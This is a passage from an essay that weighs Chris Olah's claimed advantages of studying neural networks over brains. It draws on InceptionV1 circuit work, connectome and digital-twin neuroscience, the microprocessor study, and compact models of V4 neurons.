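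The researchers assumed that all cells of the same type have the same properties, which left only 734 unknown values. They found these by training the model to estimate motion in videos, without fitting it to any recordings from flies. The model's neurons then behaved much like real ones, and its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

This narrows Olah's second advantage considerably for one part of one small brain. But the researchers had to know what the circuit was for to choose motion as the training task. They also trained 50 versions of the model from different starting values, and these didn't all reach the same solution, so the connectome and the task together did not uniquely determine the missing values.

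In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) gave one artificial network the same connections as another, left the properties of its neurons unknown, and trained it to produce the same output. The two networks' internal activity often differed, but recordings from a small subset of neurons were enough to make their activity match. If this holds for real brains, neuroscientists will need some recordings as well as the map of connections, but they won't need to measure every property of every cell.

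### Wiring and activity in the same mouse

The MICrONS dataset, in which Ding and colleagues traced connected pairs of cells, covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes recordings of about 75,000 neurons and an electron microscopy reconstruction with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Software traced most of the cells, and people have corrected only some of them in detail, so the map still contains many errors and broken branches.

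A companion paper, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025), reports that excitatory cells with similar responses connect more often than their positions alone would predict. This "like-to-like" rule held across layers and between visual areas. The features that cells respond to predicted their fine-scale connections, but the locations of their receptive fields did not.

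The wiring of InceptionV1's curve detectors follows a rule similar to the one found in mice. But in InceptionV1, anyone can read the weight between any pair of neurons at each position in the filter. The mouse rule describes an average tendency over many pairs of excitatory cells, and it is not enough to rebuild a particular cell.

### Shared weights and the neuron count

The third advantage Olah lists is weight sharing, which lets researchers study each neuron once instead of at every position. He compared about 150 million neurons in human V1 with only about 1,000 in InceptionV1's early vision, "very expansively defined". The comparison is fair as a measure of how much there is to study, but it is misleading about the systems' sizes because it counts V1's cells at every position and InceptionV1's channels only once.

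Counting the network's units at all positions gives these numbers:

| Layer | Channels | Positions | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 112 × 112 = 12,544 | 802,816 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 56 × 56 = 3,136 | 200,704 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 56 × 56 = 3,136 | 602,112 |
| mixed3a | 256 | 28 × 28 = 784 | 200,704 |
| mixed3b | 480 | 28 × 28 = 784 | 376,320 |
| Total | 1,056 | | 2,182,656 |

V1 has about 142,000 times as many neurons as InceptionV1 has channels in these layers, but only about 69 times as many as it has units. The anatomists Geneviève Leuba and Rudolf Kraftsik estimated in 1994 that V1 has about 140 million neurons in each half of the brain, so Olah's figure may cover only one side. In that case, the ratio of neurons to units would be closer to 130.

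Olah also wrote that weight sharing often reduces the number of distinct neurons in early vision "by 10,000x or even more". For InceptionV1 this is true only of conv2d0. The later layers have fewer positions, so the reduction over all five layers is about 2,070-fold. That is still large, and nobody could have inspected two million units individually.

Nothing comparable forces two cells in the cortex to have identical connections. The fly's visual system comes closer, because it consists of hundreds of similar columns, each with many of the same cell types. Lappalainen and colleagues could therefore reasonably assume in their model that cells of one type have the same properties, though real cells of the same type will differ somewhat.

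Olah concluded that "we can just literally study every single neuron". Studying every neuron would still miss features that no single neuron represents, like the extra curve detectors in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* points out that biological neurons perform more sophisticated computations than artificial ones. A cell in V1 may therefore take more work to explain than a channel in InceptionV1, and it has far more neighbours.

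### Optimizing the input

The fourth advantage is feature visualization. Olah considered it especially useful because researchers don't know in advance what a neuron might respond to, so they can't list the possibilities and test each one. He argued that if visualizing a neuron produces a whole dog's head, the neuron must detect one.

This holds only if the optimization procedure adds nothing of its own. Without restrictions, it often produces fine, noise-like patterns, so researchers add rules that favour more natural images. Olah warned that these rules can influence the result.

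His conclusion about the dog's head is also slightly too strong. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are 1 when an image contains eyes, a snout and fur, and 0 otherwise. Consider two possible neurons:

neuron 1 = ReLU(a + b + c)

neuron 2 = ReLU(a + b + c − 2)

Neurons 1 and 2 both respond most to an image that contains all three parts, so the picture produced for either one would be a dog's head. But neuron 1 also responds to fur alone, while neuron 2 responds only when all three parts are present. The picture shows what increases a neuron's response, but finding out which parts are necessary for it requires removing them one at a time.

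Neuroscientists can now optimize images for real neurons too. Ponce and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, showed computer-generated images to monkeys while recording from single neurons. A program repeatedly selected the images that excited a neuron most and varied them to make the next set. The method needs no model of the neuron, but it works by trial and error because nobody can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect a living cell.

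Other researchers optimize the image on a digital twin of the cell and then show it to the animal. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work* describes twins compact enough to study filter by filter. Olah doubted that such a proxy could establish cause, since the image might contain things that excite the model but make no difference to the real cell. This worry is reasonable, and experimenters can address it by removing part of the image and showing the animal what remains. Ding and colleagues did this in their mice by testing the texture without the fixed pattern.

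### Editing

Fifth, researchers can change any part of an artificial network. Olah mentions experiments in which other researchers deleted neurons to remove trees and windows from generated images, or blinded a game-playing agent to one kind of enemy without harming its other abilities.

Optogenetics lets neuroscientists switch cells on and off with light, and it has become much more precise. Marshel and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, activated chosen cells in mouse V1 that responded most to stripes at a certain angle. Mice that had learned to report the angle of stripes behaved as if they had seen those stripes. But neuroscientists have no comparable way to set thousands of chosen synapses to chosen strengths. They also have to weigh what they might learn against the animals' suffering. Olah was relieved to avoid that tradeoff, though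 he thought people should ask whether networks might one day deserve moral consideration too.

Even when researchers can make any edit, the results can be hard to interpret. Redundancy complicates both deletion experiments on networks and optogenetics, and in both, holding a neuron at an unusual value can put the system in a state that no picture would produce. The advantage of networks is that researchers can repeat the edit thousands of times with small variations and then undo it.

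### A curve circuit written by hand

The group's most ambitious edit was in *Curve Circuits*, where they rebuilt the curve detectors of mixed3b and everything that leads up to them.

They began by reading the learned weights layer by layer and sorting the neurons into families. In their account, Gabor filters combine into detectors for short, rough lines. These combine into detectors for clearer lines and small curves, which then combine into the curve detectors. At each step, the weight from an earlier neuron is positive wherever the line or curve it detects would lie along the one the later neuron detects and point in the same direction.

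The finished curve detectors respond most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Neighbouring positions in mixed3a are 8 pixels apart, so a 5×5 filter reaches 16 pixels to either side of its centre. Over that distance the curve departs from a straight line by only about 2 pixels, much less than one step of the grid, so the positions of the positive weights hardly distinguish a curve from a straight edge. But the curve's direction changes by about 15 degrees on each side, so the detector can identify the curve from inputs that respond to slightly different angles at its two ends, or from inputs that already respond to small curves.

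Olah then wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network using rules of this kind, and Nick Cammarata extended it for the article. Olah called it a "clean room" reimplementation, a software term for rewriting a program without copying the original, because he set the weights without consulting InceptionV1's. The program set around 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. Most families consist of rotated copies of one neuron, so a rule for one member also gives the others, which reduces what someone has to understand by a factor of about 50.

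The group showed both networks the same drawings of curves and found that the hand-built neurons approximated InceptionV1's over a range of radii and orientations. The hand-built neurons coped less well with colour and texture. In InceptionV1, the shape-detecting families gradually take in signals about both, which the hand-built circuit mostly leaves out.

From the resemblance, *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) draws the strong conclusion that the group's account "accurately reflects the mechanistic organization" of the circuit. The success is good evidence that the group understood how such a circuit could work, since someone who had misunderstood the main steps would be unlikely to produce working curve detectors from five layers of hand-set weights. But two circuits can respond alike to drawings of curves and still differ inside. With full access, one can test the account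 more strictly by comparing the handwritten weights with the learned ones. Many of the small weights that the group didn't understand would presumably show up as differences.

Photographs would also be a harder test than drawings. In his note, Olah wrote that the group spliced the rebuilt circuit into a model, but not how well the model classified images afterwards. That result would be easy to express as a number. If A is the network's accuracy with its own curve detectors, B its accuracy with those detectors deleted, and C its accuracy with the handwritten ones in their place, the share of the loss that the replacement recovers is

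(C − B) / (A − B)

With made-up values of 70%, 66% and 69%, the replacement would recover three quarters of the loss. A − B would also show how much the network depends on its curve detectors, which would help answer the question raised by the deletion experiments of Morcos and colleagues. If A and B were nearly equal, the recovered share would mean little, and researchers would have to look at images in which curves matter most.

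More recent work suggests the group may have divided the circuit into the wrong pieces. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies a new method to InceptionV1's curve detectors. A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activity with separate directions, whereas this method groups several directions into a block that can represent a continuous range of values. One block covered every curve orientation. By this account, each neuron and each of Gorton's features captures part of one continuous code.

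The block also explains why some families of curve neurons can't distinguish a curve from the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. One part of the block represents an orientation θ by cos θ and sin θ, which change sign when the curve turns by 180 degrees, and another part uses cos 2θ and sin 2θ, which stay the same. According to the paper, these families use the second part.

The handwritten circuit can still be right, since a set of neurons with evenly spaced orientations can represent the same continuous quantity. But a researcher can read the weights correctly and still miss a simpler description of what they do together.

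### Studying the same network

Olah's last advantage is that he and his colleagues could all study the same "brain". They knew that neuron 447 in the layer mixed4c of their standard copy of InceptionV1 was a car detector, and researchers elsewhere could examine the same neuron. Over time they identified thousands of neurons that anyone could build on. A physiologist who finds an interesting cell in a monkey soon loses access to it, and no other laboratory can study it.

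Neuroscientists share more than they used to. In the International Brain Laboratory, laboratories around the world train mice on the same task and publish the recordings. Anyone can analyse the MICrONS data, which come from one mouse, but nobody can run a new experiment on that mouse. Access to a network's weights offers the least advantage over studying simple animals. Biologists have named each of the roundworm's 302 neurons and can find the same ones in another worm, and they can also match many neurons between flies.

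The drawback of sharing one network is that what researchers learn about it may not apply to any other. If engineers trained InceptionV1 again from different random weights, neuron 447 of mixed4c would probably detect something other than cars, and they would have to search for the car detector again. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said of one comparison between models that the second was "literally learning the same weights". If that were common, findings from InceptionV1 would apply to other networks once someone had matched up the neurons. Otherwise, the group's shared knowledge would resemble a very thorough study of a single animal.

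## Whether full access is enough for understanding

Even if every finding about InceptionV1 applied to other networks, Olah's case for studying networks would still rest on an assumption about what access can do for a researcher. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers know every weight in a network and can record every activation.
2. Someone who knows a system that completely can work out how it produces its outputs.
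3. Neuroscientists know far less about brains, so networks are easier to understand.

Olah's claim that artificial networks are easier to understand than brains requires only that full access helps, and he never said that it was enough. In his 2020 slides, he called the steps of reverse engineering a network "not at all easy". But he also challenged other researchers to understand one network fully, with InceptionV1 as the obvious target, and asked how anyone would formalise that goal. Meeting the challenge would require something much closer to the assumption that complete knowledge of a network's parts is enough to understand it.

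Neuroscientists had already used a different machine to test the assumption that full access is enough for understanding. The two most relevant papers came out before the Circuits thread, so neither is a judgement of it.

### Three video games on a simulated chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a computer chip the way neuroscientists study a brain. They chose the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. Another team had photographed the silicon of several chips through a microscope and worked out how the 6502's 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulation based on this work gave the voltage on every wire, without noise or gaps. Engineers also understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check their conclusions against how it actually works.

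The chip's "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each without a player, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play properly. They then disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
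|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

A neuroscientist who saw only these results might conclude that the chip contains transistors specific to the game Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording called this kind of finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform general operations such as addition.

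For example, suppose a fault stops the chip from carrying a 1 out of the lowest binary digit. The chip still adds 2 and 4 correctly, because neither number has a 1 in that position, but 3 + 5 comes out as 6. A game that adds only even numbers before its first frame will start normally, while one that adds 3 and 5 may not, even though the damaged part has no special connection with either game.

Jonas and Kording also tried several other standard methods:

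| Method | What they found | Why it didn't help much |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves | A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples they showed had no direct role in setting that brightness |
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as transistors that store a state | The chip has only one physical type |
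| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, but strong coordination overall, as in brains | The interactions behind this pattern were very simple |
| Average activity of regions | Rhythms that looked like brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Several real influences between parts of the chip | It missed at least one obvious influence |
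| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | This explained little about how the chip processes information |

Some of these findings were true, but none came close to the textbook explanation, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes a stored number or sends a signal to the outside world.

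### Whether the data or the methods failed

Jonas and Kording blamed the methods, since their record of the chip was as complete as it could be. They were mostly right, but their experiments were also limited. Ten seconds of starting up three games uses only part of what a processor can do. Jonas and Kording thought deleting transistors would be much more informative if the chip were repeating a single operation, such as the same addition. They didn't write programs to do this, because physiologists can't make a brain perform one computation at a time.

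The Circuits group used some of the same tools, including tuning curves and deletions, but with better control. A transistor's tuning curve related its activity to something the game drew, and both could depend on which stage the game had reached. InceptionV1 has no memory of earlier images, so a neuron's response depends only on the current image when the weights are fixed. The group could also draw test images of curves that differed in a single property, which rules out many accidental correlations.

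Jonas and Kording also used the wiring differently from the group. They sorted transistors statistically by their connections, while the group first worked out what neurons responded to and then read the weights between them. The group also rebuilt one circuit by hand. This is close to a standard Jonas and Kording discuss, under which you understand a part of a system when you can describe it well enough to replace it with a synthetic one.

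The chip study is good evidence that full access to a system isn't enough to understand it. It is weaker evidence against circuit analysis, which it didn't test. In 2017, Jonas and Kording already acknowledged some progress in explaining image classifiers, though they still considered more complex networks "completely opaque".

The chip also had one advantage over InceptionV1, because Jonas and Kording already knew how it worked. They wanted neuroscientists to test their methods on systems like this before trusting those methods on brains. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a similar role for artificial networks, but an ordinary trained network doesn't come with an account of its algorithm. The group's hand-written curve circuit does, so one could give its weights, without labels, to researchers who had never seen the program behind it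 and ask them to recover the algorithm.

According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, Olah argued in his Cosyne keynote that if researchers can't figure out language models, they probably can't figure out the brain either. Jonas and Kording had made the same argument about processors. The argument is reasonable, but success with an easier system doesn't guarantee success with a brain.

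### Marr's three levels

Jonas and Kording explained what a satisfying answer would look like using the three levels that Marr had outlined with Tomaso Poggio. He et al. later applied these levels to interpretability. The chip's adding circuit and InceptionV1's curve detectors show how the levels differ.

| Level | Question | Adding circuit | Curve detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Finding the sum of two numbers | Detecting a curve at a certain orientation |
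| Algorithmic | What steps does it take, and on what representations? | Add binary digits from right to left and carry any 1s | Combine evidence from short lines whose angles follow the curve |
| Implementation | What parts carry out the steps? | Transistors arranged as logic gates | Weights, sums and ReLUs |

Full access is access to the implementation. Jonas and Kording had this, but their methods didn't find the algorithm they wanted. The circuits group also started from the implementation, but they knew something at the computational level too. They knew that InceptionV1 classified photographs, and they could guess that curves would be useful for this. The neuroscientist John Krakauer and the podcaster Jim Rutt have discussed using Marr's levels in order, starting with the goal of a behaviour, then looking for the algorithm, and only then for the neurons that implement it.

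The levels are partly independent, because gears can carry out the same addition as transistors. In nervous systems too, circuits with quite different parameters can produce similar activity, as Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed in a 2004 paper that He and colleagues cite. A complete list of weights may therefore include many details that don't affect the algorithm, and the list alone won't show which ones.

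### Whether a trained network has a short description

Kording returned to the question two years later in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019). He and Lillicrap pointed out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand that code and can teach it to students, but nobody can explain how the trained network, with its millions of weights, tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording proposed that, at least so far, people have only felt they understood a system when they could describe it compactly.

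Lillicrap and Kording illustrated this with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following just three rules. Nobody knows a short set of rules that makes a Go player unbeatable, although people have long written instructional books about the game. They think this is because the rules for playing Go well are "heavy tailed", meaning that after you learn any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of useful information.

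A rough calculation shows how much a long list of rules can miss when the tail is heavy. Suppose a game has a million useful rules, and each rule's value is proportional to one divided by its rank, so the tenth is worth a tenth as much as the first. The first ten rules then supply about 20% of the total value and the first thousand about 52%, so a book of a thousand rules would be exhausting to read and still leave out almost half the value.

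Lillicrap and Kording also point to the enormous number of possible games of Go. This is a weaker argument, because a game that can be played in a huge number of ways may still have a short winning strategy. In Nim, for example, each player in turn removes objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps get larger, but one rule is enough to win from any winnable position: write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column.

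Lillicrap and Kording's evidence from networks is more direct. Researchers had found it hard to compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed versions were no easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that this difficulty reflects the world itself, since much of what people know about objects consists of unrelated facts. Balloons, for instance, are rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song has red ones in it. No general principle would let someone work out these facts, so a system that knows this much about thousands of kinds of objects has to store them.

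Lillicrap and Kording thought researchers should aim to understand a network's architecture, its objective and its learning rule. For brains, this would mean studying anatomy, development and the rules by which synapses change. They noted that human DNA contains at most about 6 billion bits of information. Even if the brain had only one trillion synapses, that would be one bit for every 167 of them, so genes can't list the strength of every connection, though they can specify how the brain should wire itself and learn.

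This proposal only partly fits Marr's levels. An objective belongs to the computational level, but a learning rule has no clear place, because it is a procedure for changing the network and Marr's algorithmic level concerns the procedure the trained network uses to recognise a cat. Poggio's 2012 revision of the levels, which He and colleagues also cite, added learning as a separate level.

Understanding the recipe also leaves questions open. Morcos and colleagues' memorising networks differed from normal ones in their training data, the part of the recipe that Lillicrap and Kording say nobody can summarise. The recipe is probably more useful to an engineer who wants to build a better network, but nobody can use it to work out why InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, or whether a particular network will fail on animals that face right.

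Lillicrap and Kording did not rule out a short description. They wrote that understanding a network trained on ImageNet might eventually be possible, and that brains might have properties, such as strong modularity or approximate linearity, that make them easier to understand than artificial networks.

Linearity can make a network easier to summarize. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes an example with 5,000 neurons whose activity stays within six dimensions because of how they are connected. A full table of connections among 5,000 neurons has 25 million entries. If the table has rank six, it can be written with at most 60,000 numbers, and 36 are enough to describe how activity in the six dimensions changes from one moment to the next. InceptionV1's ReLUs make it nonlinear, which rules out such a simple summary of the whole network,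 but its parts may still have short descriptions.

### How much of InceptionV1 has been compressed

Lillicrap and Kording suggested that success would mean having a language for describing trained networks that is useful enough for a programmer to write code that constructs a powerful image classifier without training it. Eighteen months later, the circuits group did this for one part of a classifier, using a short program to fill in the weights. *Curve Circuits* describes the result as reverse engineering "a non-trivial learned algorithm". Because the program is short, it is strong evidence that some learned weights can be compressed.

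However, the program covers only a small part of InceptionV1. It set around 50,000 weights. By the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published, that is about 7% of the 675,000 or so weights in the first five layers and less than 1% of the roughly seven million in the whole network. The comparison is rough because the hand-built network may arrange its weights differently and does less than the original.

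Counting the neurons that Olah's group said they understood gives a higher figure, about 30%. But knowing what a neuron responds to is a lower standard than being able to write its weights. The group argued in *Curve Detectors* that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to reverse engineering the whole network, but they immediately added that not every neuron is meaningful.

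Later methods could lengthen or shorten the description. Gorton's autoencoder for mixed3b replaced 480 neurons with 3,840 features, though each feature may be easier to describe. *Structuring Sparsity* needed only one block for all the curves.

Curves are also an especially favourable case, because the detectors are rotated copies of one another and geometry determines which short lines make up a curve. A programmer has no similar rule for distinguishing a beagle from a foxhound. Lillicrap and Kording expected good models where the world is simple, and their example was the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. The hand-written curve circuit is therefore compatible with their view. It shows that early vision contains some of these simple problems, but not how far into the network they extend.

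Another encouraging example comes from outside the thread. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Goncalves and Welchman trained to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. The network has to work out which points in the two images correspond. When the researchers traced its weights, they found that it mainly used negative weights to suppress bad matches, rather than looking for good ones as one would expect. This finding can be explained in one sentence, and it gave neuroscientists a new idea about how depth perception might work.

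Olah reported in his slides that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely not to learn features that track anything meaningful. His list of open questions included when such features form. If networks often lack them, the success with InceptionV1 may depend as much on the task and the training images as on the researchers' methods.

Measuring compression would be more informative than arguing about it in general. Researchers could replace more and more of InceptionV1 with hand-written rules and plot its accuracy against the length of the program. If a few pages of code recovered most of the accuracy, Lillicrap and Kording would have been too pessimistic about this network. If each further percentage point of accuracy needed many more pages, that would confirm the heavy tail.

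### How many biological details matter

Neuroscientists have since proposed ways to combine the study of learning with the study of what a network has learned. In *If deep learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2021), Andrew Saxe, Stephanie Nelli and Christopher Summerfield discuss how to understand brains using deep networks, which learn their computations instead of having a theorist specify them. They consider comparing learning over time as well as behaviour and neural representations. Their article is about deep learning in neuroscience generally and isn't a response to the thread.

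Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, are more optimistic about single neurons. They argue that a system's task, its architecture and a few biological constraints may be enough to explain its algorithm and the tuning of its cells. The two constraints they emphasise are that firing rates can't be negative and that activity uses energy. They suspect that many other details, such as ion channels and dendrites, usually help the brain run its algorithms without determining which ones it uses.

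An example with two neurons shows how this could work. Suppose the neurons have to represent two independent quantities, *x* and *y*, each equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. Each neuron can represent one quantity, with a baseline that keeps its activity from going negative:

x + 1 and y + 1

Or each can represent a mixture:

(x + y)/√2 + √2 and (x − y)/√2 + √2

Both pairs contain the same information. If energy use is proportional to the square of activity, the first pair uses 2.67 units on average and the second uses 4.67, because mixtures reach further below zero and need a higher baseline. A brain that saves energy should therefore tend to have neurons that each have one meaning.

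This depends on the quantities reaching their extremes together. If |x| + |y| never exceeds 1, the mixed neurons need a baseline of only 0.71 while the unmixed neurons still need 1, so mixing uses less energy. Whittington and Dorrell therefore expect neurons to have single meanings only for some input distributions.

They also describe an experiment by other researchers in which looking at single neurons is enough to tell which algorithm a small ReLU network has learned. The network can solve a problem either by memorising four cases separately or by using an extra input that gives the answer directly but may be very faint. It uses two neurons to read the extra input when that input is strong, and four neurons, one for each case, when it is faint.

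This is encouraging for circuit analysis, and Whittington and Dorrell say their view brings neuroscience closer to mechanistic interpretability, though they are discussing that field as a whole, not judging the thread. Their argument also weakens the conclusion that networks are easier to understand than brains, since they think the same two constraints may make the brain more interpretable than people often assume. InceptionV1's ReLUs also make its activity non-negative, but it still has polysemantic neurons, so that constraint alone isn't enough to prevent them.

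Whittington and Dorrell admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Most of their evidence comes from areas involved in navigation and planning. They say vision needs much more work, because neuroscientists don't know the algorithm and often don't know the task.

### Reading a brain to find its learning rules

Adam Marblestone, whose organisation funds brain-mapping projects, has used Lillicrap and Kording's argument to defend mapping the brain's wiring. On December 30, 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why a perfect map of the brain would help, when researchers have every weight of a language model and still can't explain why it is intelligent.

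Marblestone replied that we already have one kind of explanation for a language model, in terms of its architecture, learning rule, initial weights and training data. He wanted neuroscientists to describe the brain in the same way and saw no need to work out how a particular circuit represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Patel objected that engineers know these things about a model because they built it, not because they inferred them from its weights, and that the brain's wiring diagram is the equivalent of the weights.

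Marblestone answered that a wiring diagram would supply a huge number of constraints on theories of how the brain learns. It could show, for example, how many kinds of reward signal the brain uses, or whether the prefrontal cortex connects to auditory areas the same way it connects to visual ones. If he is right, a map of a brain could be more useful than the weights of a language model because we know less about brains. Researchers already know how a language model is built and trained, so they can use its weights only to find out what it learned, but a brain map might help them discover how the brain learns, which nobody yet knows.

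This is plausible but unproven. A map of connections at one moment doesn't show how they change, so two learning rules that produce similar wiring would be hard to tell apart. Marblestone accepted that merely simulating the map from the bottom up wouldn't reveal the rule. He expects the map to help mainly researchers who already have candidate rules to compare. Similarly, Jonas and Kording thought they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain adders.

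In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, Marblestone gave a more specific reason to expect results. Following the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, he divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and a mostly innate part that supplies goals and rewards, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. A complete map of the fruit fly's brain is consistent with this division. The fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which signals to different compartments of a centre for learning associations. In mice, a disproportionate number of cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, interprets such findings as evidence for the same division. The findings are compatible with it, but those regions could have more varied cell types for other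 reasons.

Marblestone was comparing brains with language models and did not discuss InceptionV1, but his priorities differ sharply from the thread's. He considers detailed circuits in the part of the brain that learns, which includes the visual cortex, the least worth decoding. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne complain that existing partial brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward. The MICrONS map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is one of these partial maps, and it is the largest map neuroscientists have used to look for counterparts of InceptionV1's circuits.

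## Neuroscientists reading circuits out of models of the cortex

A digital twin is a network trained to predict the responses of cells in an animal's visual cortex. A physiologist can read the connection strengths in the twin, which she can't do in a monkey's cortex, and then test what she finds on the animal. Ding and colleagues mainly used their twin to choose and generate images for mice. Some neuroscientists now also trace how a twin's weights produce its responses, which is close to what Olah's group did with InceptionV1.

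### From the model to the cell

To learn about a cell's wiring this way, one has to reason roughly as follows:

1. The model predicts how the cell responds to images that nobody used to train it.
2. The model produces its responses through a certain circuit.
3. The cell therefore gets its responses from a similar circuit.

Researchers can check the first statement with experiments on the animal, and anyone with the weights can check the second. The third doesn't follow from them, because networks with the same output can differ internally, as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar showed in their experiment. Someone who builds a twin of a cortical cell usually doesn't know the cell's connections, so the circuit in the twin is a hypothesis about the cell.

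Olah's doubt about images optimized on a model concerned the first statement, and a little algebra shows why it is reasonable. Write the model's response to an image *x* as the cell's response plus an error:

m(x) = r(x) + e(x)

A program that searches for the image with the largest m will tend to pick images with a large e as well as a large r. The model will therefore tend to overestimate the cell's response to the winning image, and part of that image may be there only because it raises e. How much this matters depends on the size of the errors, so one has to show the image to the animal and measure the cell's response.

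### Compressing a model of V4

The most thorough attempt to read a circuit out of a deep network model of the cortex concerns V4, the area with cells tuned to curvature. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, a 2023 preprint, Cowley, Stan and colleagues asked whether neuroscientists who model the cortex with deep networks have only replaced one complicated system with another. The work appeared in Nature on February 25, 2026, according to a news release by Samuel Diamond of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Cowley told Michigan Public (2026) that "we're very impoverished in our understanding of how these AI systems work", and he wanted a model small enough to understand.

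Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020) had seen the same problem in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*. Models with hundreds of filters made it hard to find a small set that accounts for each cell, so they used compressed networks.

Cowley and colleagues began by making the model larger, with 60 million parameters. It passed each image through the early and middle layers of ResNet50, a network trained to recognise objects, and then through a group of smaller networks whose outputs it averaged. They recorded from electrodes implanted in V4 in three macaques, typically showing about 2,000 images in a session, and trained the model on 44 sessions with about 78,000 different images in all.

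They then compressed the large model in two steps, distillation and pruning. For distillation, they collected its predictions for 12 million photographs and trained a small network, with five layers of 100 filters each, to reproduce them. For pruning, they removed filters that contributed little, retrained the network, and stopped when its performance had dropped by 5%. They repeated this for every V4 neuron, so each had its own compact model.

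These are the preprint's median scores on recordings left out of training. A score of 1 would mean that a model predicted everything except noise. The sizes of the ResNet50 and compact models are calculated from ratios in the preprint.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer of ResNet50, with a weighted sum for each neuron | About 6 million | 0.45 |
| Large model | 60 million | 0.60 |
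| Compact model | About 12,000 | 0.55 |
| Small network trained directly on the recordings | Not given | 0.11 |

The researchers needed a large model to get a small one because, as the last row shows, a few thousand recorded responses were not enough to train the small network. The large model could generate as many artificial responses as they wanted. But distillation also passes the large model's mistakes on to the small one.

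A typical compact model has 164 filters, few enough to draw in one diagram. It has fewer parameters than the curve circuit that Olah's group wrote by hand, which has roughly 50,000 weights. Cowley and colleagues call its accuracy equivalent to the large model's, which is slightly generous. It leaves 45% of the explainable variation in a typical neuron unexplained, so even a complete account of the compact model would cover only about half of what the cell does.

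### A detector for small dots

The researchers' main example was a compact model that responded most to three or four small dots. It tolerated changes in the dots' positions but not in their size. They found no round filters of the right size with a positive centre and a negative surround in the model, though one would expect such a detector to contain them.

The researchers looked for the source of the preference for small dots by deleting filters one at a time and measuring whether the model still distinguished dots of different sizes. It stopped doing so when they deleted one particular filter in the fourth layer, but deleting any single filter in the third layer made little difference. The preference therefore had to come from several third-layer filters together. The researchers then deleted third-layer filters cumulatively, each time choosing the one whose loss mattered least. They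 could remove 40 of the 54 with little effect, and only about ten contributed strongly.

They examined the six most important. Four of these filters respond to curved pieces of outline, one for each corner of a dot, and the other two inhibit the detector when the image contains large edges. At each position *p*, the model in effect calculates

s(p) = ReLU( c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ − e₁ − e₂ )

where the c's are the outputs of the curve filters at that position and the e's are the strengths of inhibition from the edge filters. The next layers add up the results over the image.

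This selects for size. In a small dot, the four corners are so close together that the curve filters' outputs fall on the same spot. With made-up numbers, if each curve filter gives 1 and each of the two edge filters subtracts 0.5, the result there is 3. In a large dot, the four outputs fall on different spots, so no spot gets more than 1. The large dot's edges are also long, so each edge filter might subtract 1, and the ReLU turns the resulting −1 into zero. A tiny dot hardly excites the curve filters at all.

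This is the kind of circuit explanation that *Zoom In* advocated. It names the parts, gives the sign of each connection and shows why the combination produces the preference, which the deletions alone would not have explained. The thread had reported a related arrangement in InceptionV1, where curve detectors feed into neurons for circles.

It isn't complete, though. The researchers think the other third-layer filters may screen out background textures or help with the number of dots, which they traced separately to the spacing of weights in the fourth-layer filter.

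### What the monkeys confirmed

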